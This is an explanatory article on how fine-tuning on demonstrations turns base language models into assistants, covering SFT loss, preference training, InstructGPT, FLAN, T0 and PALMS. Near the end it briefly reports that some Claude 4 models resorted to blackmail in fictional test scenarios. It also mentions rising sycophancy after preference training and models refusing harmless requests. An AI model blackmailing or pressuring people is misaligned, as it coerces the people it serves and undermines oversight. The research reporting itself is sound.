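# Fine-tuning language models on curated examples of good behaviour, and the limits of expert-written demonstrations

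## How training on examples turns a text predictor into an assistant

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their knowledge from training on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, but this does not make them assistants. One of the simplest ways to train them further is to give them examples of good answers to imitate. A fairly small number of carefully chosen examples can make a model more helpful, more honest and less likely to assist with harm. However, no set of examples covers every situation, good examples take skilled people a long time to write, and a model can pick up habits from them that nobody intended. OpenAI researchers described early hand-written sets in 2021 and 2022, and developers have since relied increasingly on answers that other models write.

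### The base model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers split a very large corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and run it through the model. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole corpus, the model acquires a good command of grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict text. Researchers call the result a base model.

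A base model continues text, so whether it answers a question depends on what usually follows such a question in its training corpus. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a list of further questions as a likely continuation, starting with the capitals of Germany and Italy. An assistant replies that the capital of France is Paris. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the pretrained version of GPT-3 may add "(2 points)", as on an exam paper. The model is working as trained in both cases, because the question often appears in quizzes and exam papers, next to more questions or a mark allocation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random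 webpage".

The base model still often has the relevant fact. Lambert prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about an internet gambling law, a plant-breeding treaty and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same Llama model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

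### Demonstrations and the training loss

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that shows how the model should behave. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes a model more likely to produce the responses in a set of demonstrations. Before training, software wraps each message in special markers that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant and where it ends. During SFT, the model learns to produce an answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and to produce the closing marker when the answer is complete. Much of the visible change from text predictor to assistant comes from learning this pattern.

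The quantity that SFT reduces, its loss, is the one from pretraining with a single alteration: only the tokens of the response count. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token after the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. The model still reads the prompt, but the sum leaves out its predictions of the prompt's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this exclusion as a factor of 1 for every response token and 0 for every input token. Lambert explains that it keeps the model from learning to predict users' questions when the developers only want it to answer them. In a conversation with several turns, some developers include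 every assistant reply in the sum, and others include only the last.

Suppose a demonstration answers the question about France with "It is Paris" followed by the end-of-turn marker, which makes four tokens if each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented to fit a model that has learned the answer but has not learned to stop after giving it.

| Response token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
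|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Total | | 4.605 |

Dividing the total by four gives a mean loss of 1.151. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.01, the chance that the model would write exactly this response, and the total loss, 4.605, is the negative logarithm of 0.01. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

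In one training step, the computer works out how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, averaged over a batch of demonstrations, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The effect is easiest to see in the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. At each position, the step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability. In the example, that is 0.9 for the end-of-turn marker, which gets the largest correction, and 0.2 for "Paris", which gets the smallest. The step lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model had given it. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, the step also slightly changes how it responds to prompts that appear in no demonstration.

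These steps are small. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, Lambert reports a peak learning rate (the setting that scales each step) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT, with 256 prompts in a batch.

### What the loss leaves out

Each demonstration shows one good answer. The step above makes "Paris" less likely as a first word, even though "Paris." would have served the user as well as "It is Paris". With many demonstrations by different writers, such effects partly cancel, and the model learns a mixture of their styles. Training does not directly make a response more likely if no writer chose it, however good it is.

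The loss also does not capture why an answer is good. Suppose a demonstration shows the assistant declining to name a safe dose of a painkiller and sending the user to a pharmacist. The writer may have declined because the user had mentioned kidney disease, or because the developer wants no dosing advice at all. Both policies produce the same tokens and therefore the same loss, so training on this example alone cannot determine which one the model will follow with the next user. More examples or a response that states its reason can narrow the choice, but someone has to think of the distinction and write it in.

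Finally, SFT does not rank the model's own mistakes by severity. If the model in the example had given "Lyon" and a lower-case "paris" a probability of 0.05 each, the step would push both scores down equally, though "Lyon" misinforms the user and "paris" is only a capitalisation error. More generally, according to CSET, standard SFT gives developers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs. SFT also never trains the model on its own writing, because the model always predicts the next token from the demonstration's text, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, a model that begins a reply badly has to continue from an opening unlike those in its training.

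The model with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best assistant, as one of the founding experiments showed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers trained the model on their demonstrations sixteen times over. The loss on demonstrations held back for testing stopped improving after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop training, but human raters preferred the models that had trained for longer.

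### Training on judgements

Preference training adds the comparison between responses that SFT lacks. A person or another model judges which of several responses to a prompt is better, and training makes the better ones more probable. In the classic version, developers first use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r$. Its loss for a pair of responses is $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If the better response scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.313. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) describes alongside SFT, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

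In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, in which case RL is the last step of preference training, or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a specific response, while training on human preferences works on whole responses and includes negative feedback on what to avoid. People also find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. But a score only approximates what developers want, and a model trained hard enough against an imperfect scorer ends up writing responses that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting a penalty from the score as the model drifted from its SFT version.

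### The order of the stages

Developers usually put SFT before RL because RL can only strengthen responses that the model already produces sometimes. A base model that responds to a question with more questions rarely produces anything worth reinforcing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, summarises SFT's contribution as "form", meaning answers in a format that a grader can assess. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes preference training as reshaping behaviour that an earlier stage has already made the model able to produce.

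InstructGPT gave this order its historical form. Some 40 contractors did the writing and judging.

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI used them for SFT on GPT-3.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one sitting produced many comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on them.
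3. The SFT model then practised on about 31,000 prompts without any human answers, and an RL algorithm named PPO adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors liked plain GPT-3 least. They preferred GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt that included worked examples, then the SFT model, and most of all the model that had gone through all three steps. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they chose the full InstructGPT over the SFT model about 73% of the time. That gap does not isolate the effect of RL, since training the full model also used many more human judgements. The whole procedure had a large enough effect that contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed these preferences at about the same rate.

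OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had rather than adding new ones, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Lambert agrees that this describes light fine-tuning but thinks it is less and less true of the largest current models, because their developers now use far more computing power for RL.

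Developers still use the three steps in 2026, but few run each step just once and in order. Tülu 3, from late 2024, already used about a million mostly model-written examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small round of RL on problems with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for work on reasoning and agents (models that act through tools over many steps). SFT can also return late in the process. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a first round of SFT and then RL. It then collected about 800,000 examples, largely the resulting model's best answers, for another round of SFT, and finished with more RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes testing models after RL and adding a round of SFT aimed at the weaknesses found. Other developers train specialist models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes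 SFT and general RL, then twelve specialists for areas such as coding and office work, and finally a stage in which a single model learns from all twelve.

Good demonstrations do not guarantee the behaviour of the finished model, because later training stages can change it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 sided with users at the expense of accuracy at different stages of its training. The rate more than doubled from the SFT stage to the DPO stage, and it stayed high through the RL that followed.

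Some developers also train on material other than raw web text and demonstrations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* lists three things used to align its Claude models: documents consistent with the company's constitution (its written account of how Claude should behave and why), chat examples of good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of training environments. Language models wrote the documents, which resemble ordinary pretraining text. Anthropic found that the improvement from these documents persisted through later RL.

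## What curated alignment data are for, and how they differ from general instruction tuning

Developers use SFT for two purposes. General instruction tuning trains a model on many language tasks phrased as instructions, such as translating a sentence or answering a question about a passage, so that it can carry out tasks on request. Alignment data are demonstrations that developers choose to also teach the model the behaviour and values they want. They include responses to dangerous requests, questions based on a mistake, and questions the model cannot answer.

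### The "helpful, honest, harmless" formula

The best-known summary of that conduct comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who defined an aligned assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because the three are easy to remember and seemed to capture most of what people want from an assistant. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it needs and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, does not misrepresent its own abilities, and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

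The formula is based on a more abstract definition, in which two agents are aligned to the degree that they rank outcomes the same way. Under this definition, the three words overlap. If harm is never in a person's best interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as a harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same condition. Honesty follows from it because people value honesty. Askell and colleagues kept the words separate because it is easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit, and because honesty seemed important enough to list separately. They also considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended.

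OpenAI adopted the formula for InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because testing honesty would mean comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, which they had no way to determine. Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), kept the three words as a pragmatic definition but raised the concern that its techniques might align models only "on the surface".

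### What the demonstrations should teach

Three adjectives leave a lot open for someone writing an answer, so developers work with more specific goals. The most basic is to get the model to take on the assistant's role and format. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story. A demonstration for this goal only has to show the assistant doing what the user asked. Taking on the role can also affect other behaviour. Askell and colleagues placed 14 fictional conversations with an assistant before a base model's input, without training the model. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Some developers also teach the assistant its name and origin. The *Beam Model Technical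 Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes handwritten and synthetic examples for this purpose. For the prompt "Who trained you?", a suitable response would be "I'm Beam, an AI assistant trained by Reflection."

Another goal is to infer what the user wants. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a notation very close to machine code. A good response might suggest a more suitable language. But the model should not make up details about the user. In an example from OpenAI's instructions for judging answers, a user asks for a polite reply to an email. The reply should not say "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend", because the user has mentioned no such plans.

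Developers also want the model to decline harmful requests without declining harmless ones. The demonstration for "How do I build a bomb?" is a polite refusal. Training on refusals alone could teach the model to turn down anything that sounds violent, so a writer might add "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" and explain how to force it to quit. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model from SK Telecom, states both aims for its safety examples. The developers removed responses that contained unsafe content or refused too much, and they preferred safe answers that still helped with any harmless part of the request.

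A truthful assistant sometimes has to reject a question's premise. If a user asks "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", the assistant should reply that it is not important. InstructGPT instead answered that there were many theories and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise.

Demonstrating uncertainty is harder, because the honest answer depends on what the model knows. One of Beam's training questions is which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili". A model that knows should answer "Wick Fowler", and one that does not should say "I don't know". A human expert who looks up the name cannot tell which to write. Writing the name may teach the model to give names it does not know, and writing "I don't know" may teach it to say so even when it knows the answer. Reflection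 therefore took these demonstrations from repeated attempts by an earlier version of Beam. It used an "I don't know" only if no attempt at that question was right, and a correct answer only if no attempt was wrong. About two-thirds of the resulting examples were abstentions.

A developer has to decide its position on contested values before anyone can write the answers. Ouyang and colleagues list "Who was the best human who ever lived?" among typical user prompts. The assistant could name someone, decline to choose, or reply "That depends on what you value most" and compare a few candidates. OpenAI had already tried writing answers to fit stated values in PALMS, a small dataset from 2021. For InstructGPT, the values came from the contractors, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when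 comparing answers, so even this small group had no single set of preferences to copy.

Finally, demonstrations give later RL enough of the desired behaviour to reinforce. Beam's developers expressed in an equation how much the starting share matters. Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's responses that show a behaviour, and let $g$ be the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$, then change during RL at a rate of approximately

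$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. For a behaviour in 1% of responses, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.0099, and for one in 20% it is 0.16. With the same reward advantage, the log-odds of the more common behaviour rise about 16 times as fast. This gives a second use for the example that answers the chili question with "I don't know": Beam rarely abstained at first, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce until SFT made abstentions more common. The developers estimated the constant from a single training run, and the equation then predicted whether RL would amplify or suppress particular misbehaviours under different rewards.

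Demonstrations can also supply the reward for RL. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) scored each response by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the SFT model and its probability under the base model. A response gets a high score if training on the demonstrations made it more likely, even if nobody wrote an answer for that prompt. On Mistral-7B, RL with this score raised the average over four kinds of test from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4.

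### Conflicts between the goals

An answer that is good by one of these standards can be bad by another. Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. An honest comment on someone's work may hurt their feelings, but if honesty and harmlessness both come down to that person's overall interests, a best answer exists in principle. The conflict is deeper when a user wants help building a bomb to use against others. No assistant can be fully aligned with two people who want incompatible things, so whoever writes the demonstration has to decide whose interests come first.

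OpenAI changed its priorities during the InstructGPT project. While contractors produced the training data, they prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness because "this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues write. The contractors could still prefer a less truthful or harmless answer, but only if the difference was slight, the answer was much more helpful, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications.

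The mismatch arose because OpenAI had not yet decided how refusals should work. Text that would be harmful from a customer-service chatbot might be useful to someone building a filter for abusive language, so the researchers thought what a model refuses should probably depend on the application. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down harmless requests. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

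One of their tests suggests that the demonstrations were not the main cause. The researchers told the largest models to complete sentences in a maximally biased and offensive way, then scored the toxicity of the results with an automatic tool. GPT-3 scored 0.285, the SFT model 0.256 and the finished InstructGPT 0.400. Toxicity therefore rose only after the model had also trained on the contractors' comparisons. The SFT model's low score may partly reflect poor writing, because contractors in related tests rated its completions the least plausible. It also had few examples of this subject to learn from, because contractors marked only 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive.

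Truthfulness can also conflict with helpfulness. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model learned to hedge from the contractors' judgements.

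Reflection tried to settle such conflicts in advance by ranking its principles for Beam. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no user or developer instruction can override them. Accuracy and instruction following come next, and then helpfulness, which covers default behaviour when nobody has asked for something else. The ranking did not confine each behaviour to the situations it was meant for. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask users for missing information, and afterwards it also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, so Reflection had to add a penalty for them.

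### FLAN and T0

General instruction tuning avoids most of these conflicts because its tasks usually come with answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets built to train and test language abilities. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrase its task as an instruction. A template for translation might turn a pair of sentences into the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response "Le chien court." They then fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and called the result FLAN.

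The researchers mainly wanted to know whether FLAN could do kinds of task that were missing from its training. To test translation, for example, they trained a version without any translation datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The instructions mattered, because models trained on the same inputs and outputs without them did much worse on new tasks. However, training with instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

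A similar project, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), produced a model named T0. Its organisers invited the research community to write templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. One template asks "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types it had not trained on. The organisers left out prompts with potentially harmful content, which is sensible for a collection of language tasks but also removes the prompts that could show a model when to refuse.

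The table compares these collections with the demonstrations for InstructGPT. T0++ is the version of T0 with the most training data.

| | General instruction tuning: FLAN and T0 | Alignment data: InstructGPT's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Templates filled in from public research datasets | Mostly contractors' own prompts, plus some from OpenAI customers |
| Standard of a good answer | A match with the label or reference text in the dataset | A response that does what the user meant, with attention to truth and harm |
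| Size | 1.2 million examples for FLAN, 96 million for T0++ | 12,725 training prompts |
| Measure of success | Automatic scores on unseen types of task | People's preferences between answers to new customers' prompts |

The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. Only 1,430 of the 12,725 prompts came from customers. OpenAI also made several training examples from a single contractor-written instruction by varying the sample cases included with it, so there were fewer than 12,725 independently written instructions. Many of the answers were short, like those in FLAN and T0. For contractors' prompts, the average demonstration was 38 tokens long, and half were no longer than 18.

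### OpenAI's direct comparison

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on the two public collections, FLAN and T0++, and compared the resulting models with their own. They cut T0++ to about 1 million examples to bring it close to FLAN's size. For each collection, they picked the version their reward model scored highest, and both versions had trained on 896,000 examples. The SFT model trained on about 204,000 examples, counting repeats, in sixteen passes through its much smaller set.

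On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors rated the FLAN and T0 models higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt. Both did worse than the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues call this difference slight, but it looks larger in direct comparisons with the SFT model, where contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time.

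This comparison is the best evidence about the data, because all three models started from GPT-3 and had only SFT. Contractors also preferred the finished InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. However, the finished InstructGPT also had preference training and RL, so those figures do not measure how much better the demonstrations were.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, public datasets favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and such tasks are rarer in public datasets because a story or a list of ideas has no single reference answer. Second, the researchers thought it was hard for public datasets to match the variety of inputs that real users care about.

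The test favoured OpenAI's own data because the prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, and the judges included contractors who had helped to write the demonstrations. Training on the demonstrations lowered scores on academic tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, and the SFT model scored 57.7. On DROP, which also involves arithmetic, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8. Each kind of data therefore did well on the kind of task it resembled. Because so few of the SFT prompts were sensitive, the experiment is better evidence that training prompts should match real use than that demonstrations can instil values.

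### The distinction in today's mixed datasets

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that training on both kinds of data would produce the broadest instruction-following model, and combining them has become common. The main SFT set for A.X K2 and a short preparatory stage together contain about 9.05 million examples of mathematics, science, code, tool use, general conversation and safety, with safety making up 0.92%. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes a similar pool. The developers found that too many examples with long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions, so they adjusted the proportions. The two kinds of data are also no longer named consistently. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as alignment from demonstrations, but their SFT data were a general collection of 326,000 examples from 11 sources, and their tests included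 school mathematics and graduate-level science.

Whole datasets therefore often can't be classified as one kind or the other, but individual examples still differ in what makes their answers good. A question about who invented a type of chili could appear in either kind. In a general question-answering dataset, only the name counts as correct, while in Beam's training "I don't know" is the right answer if the model does not know the name. A.X K2's safety examples also have their own standard. The developers sorted safety prompts into 50 combinations of subject area and task type, each with a written specification of what a safe response requires. A model then wrote each answer using the relevant specification.

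Some developers also keep the two kinds of data apart during training. Reflection trained one version of Beam for agentic tasks and another for alignment, then merged them, although more than half of the alignment version's demonstrations were also used to train the agentic version. Anthropic used the distinction to investigate why some of its Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. The researchers considered faults in the alignment data and faults in the capabilities data as separate explanations. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the alignment data, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and lacked agentic tasks. Improving only the alignment-specific SFT data made the behaviour much rarer.

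Researchers can also vary the proportions directly. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests whether safety training done before SFT has lasting effects. It follows that training with one of three SFT sets of 10,000 examples: all safety, all general, or half of each. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varied the share of safety examples more finely, from 0% to 60%, while keeping the total the same. A small share made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but raising it beyond about 5% brought little further improvement. Safety examples are the easiest part of alignment data to label and count, but adding them hardly changed scores on two tests of the models' broader values, and differences in pretraining mattered far more.

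## How a set of demonstrations is written

Once a developer has decided what its examples should teach, someone has to work out what each answer should contain. PALMS, OpenAI's 2021 attempt to make GPT-3's answers fit stated values, is a good case to follow because much of the working material is public. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) published their positions on sensitive subjects, some of the outlines they gave their writer, and the finished answers to the same questions. The method grew out of a project for a customer who wanted respectful behaviour from GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

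The developers choose topics, describe how the model should behave on each, write prompts, have someone answer them, fine-tune the model and evaluate it. They then return to whichever earlier step needs improvement.

### From a position to an answer

Solaiman and Dennison listed sensitive subjects, including bereavement, drugs, mental health and slurs, and chose eight broad categories to work on. For each category they wrote a position and their reasons for it. On health, the model should not diagnose conditions or recommend treatment, because unlicensed medical advice can be both illegal and dangerous. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. They wrote a general position on injustice because "lack of a position is still a position", but found the subject too complex for a separate position on every kind.

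The prompt "What makes a person beautiful?" belongs to the category of human characteristics and behaviour. For this category, the position is that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. Solaiman and Dennison reasoned that promoting one standard could reinforce unhealthy, unattainable or "imperialist" ideals. They turned the position into a short outline for this question: beauty depends on each person's preferences, and people prefer different physical or personal qualities.

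A professional writer then turned the outline into four sentences. The answer begins "The attractiveness of a person is a highly subjective measure" and adds that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. It ends with examples: some people focus mainly on facial features, others on personality, and others on body shape and size.

The writer also had a style guide for "encyclopedic" answers. Answers had to be correct, relevant and concise, with no first person, anecdotes, opinions or contractions. They were supposed to start with a simple answer, end with a summary and be 100 to 400 words long. The researchers did not enforce every rule. The beauty answer has 84 words and no closing summary, and answers in the finished set ranged from 40 to 340 words.

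GPT-3 trained only on the questions and answers, without the positions or outlines, so each answer had to convey the position by itself. This left much to the writer's judgment. For the prompt "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?", the outline covers only medical advice: refer the user to a licensed professional and do not recommend alternative treatments. The writer instead treated the question as a sign of danger and suggested contacting a trusted person, the police or a domestic violence hotline, without mentioning the scar. This fits the researchers' position on abuse, but someone who followed the outline literally would have written a different answer.

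The quality of the writing mattered too. One of the researchers, who was not a professional writer, wrote the first version of the dataset. The model trained on it produced answers of the same poor quality, which also tended to be more biased. Solaiman and Dennison did not investigate the bias, but hired a writer for the next version.

### Choosing the prompts

Only 10 of the 80 prompts in the final set addressed categories in which GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 were about broad subjects such as history, science, technology and government policy. One was "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" and another was about the difference between validation and cross-validation in statistics. The writer answered the broad prompts without outlines, and the researchers then checked the answers against their positions and changed them where necessary. OpenAI kept these prompts and answers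 private under its data policy, so outsiders cannot tell how much they also taught the model about values.

The researchers chose the number 70 after small trials. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on increasing numbers of their own question-and-answer pairs and tracked its punctuation, the length of its answers and whether it answered the question. These measures had mostly levelled off by about 60 examples. The trials therefore indicate how many examples GPT-3 needed to learn the form of a good answer, which may differ from the number needed to learn a value.

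### Training, testing and revising

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with two passes through the 80 examples. The largest model trained on four examples at a time, so it updated its parameters only 40 times. Its learning rate was a thirtieth of the default. In the loss, prompt tokens counted a tenth as much as answer tokens, whereas they usually don't count at all. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's training text.

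To test whether any well-written text would have the same effect, the researchers trained control models on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. They then compared the original, control and PALMS models on 40 new questions, five from each category. Each model answered every question three times. Three people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched OpenAI's position, without knowing which model had written it. An automatic tool, Perspective API, also estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic.

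The PALMS models received higher human ratings and lower toxicity scores than the other models, and the effect was strongest in the largest models. The largest GPT-3 model had the highest toxicity score of any size without PALMS and the lowest with it. The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the other two groups. The table shows the average human ratings for the models with 175 billion parameters.

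| Category | GPT-3 | GPT-3 after PALMS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
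| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The largest gain was in the category that includes beauty. One of its test questions was "Who is the most beautiful person?" GPT-3 described an old man with grandchildren who has reached the end of his life "healthy, wealthy and wise". The PALMS model replied that it depends on who you ask and listed things that different people value, much as the training answer does. It also said that some people may consider race or nationality most important, which was not in the training answer. Solaiman and Dennison found similar training prompts for only 6 of the 40 test questions, so the model was not just repeating answers to familiar questions.

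The gains were smallest for sexual activity and terrorism. None of the five targeted examples the researchers published covers either subject, which may partly explain this. But each average in the table comes from only 15 answers, so the differences between categories are imprecise. Some of the PALMS model's answers were still harmful. When a child described being abused by a teacher, the model's answer identified the abuse and included a suggestion to tell someone, but it also included the claim that the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice.

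Some of the PALMS models' advantage over the control models may come from practice at answering questions, because the PALMS examples were answers to questions and the tests consisted of questions, while the control passages were ordinary prose. The human ratings also measure agreement with OpenAI's positions, since a rater who followed the instructions would have given a low score to a well-argued answer claiming that beauty has objective standards.

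Another test revealed biases the researchers had not intended. They had the models complete openings such as "People would describe her as" 800 times and recorded the top descriptive word for each group. After PALMS, the largest model's word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" (which the researchers took as a reference to Islamism) to "Heterosexual". Smaller PALMS models produced "Tomboy" for women and "Intelligence" for Jewish people. Solaiman and Dennison count all three as new biases. Some old biases also remained, such as the smallest PALMS model's word for Muslims, "Terrorism". A single word per group is a crude measure, though, as the largest PALMS model's word for men, "Computer", shows.

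Training on so few examples did little damage to the model's other abilities. On most of 18 capability tests, the largest PALMS model scored within one percentage point of the original, and its biggest drop was about two points, on six-digit addition. But thirteen of the tests were arithmetic, and the researchers left out two standard collections of language tests for lack of time.

As part of their method, Solaiman and Dennison used questions separate from the final test set to find where the model was still weak, and they improved the dataset once before the final tests. Keeping the two sets of questions separate matters because a writer who sees the test questions can write examples that fit them.

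### The same work with 40 contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed about 13,000 demonstrations on almost any subject a customer might raise. The contractors who wrote them worked from general instructions and their own judgement, so the choice of contractors mattered more. OpenAI found candidates through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used a screening test to select about 40.

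Ouyang and colleagues describe a test in which candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups in which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on marking and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. The researchers did not apply these thresholds strictly and made the final choice subjectively. The test was meant to find people good at recognising harm, but it also favoured people whose judgement resembled the researchers'.

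The contractors had to write most of the prompts as well, because people did not often give the original GPT-3 plain instructions. They wrote three kinds:

- Plain prompts were any tasks the contractors could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several solved cases. For "Give the sentiment for a tweet", a contractor might write four tweets and label each one positive or negative. OpenAI could turn these into four training examples, each showing three labelled tweets and leaving the fourth for the model to label.
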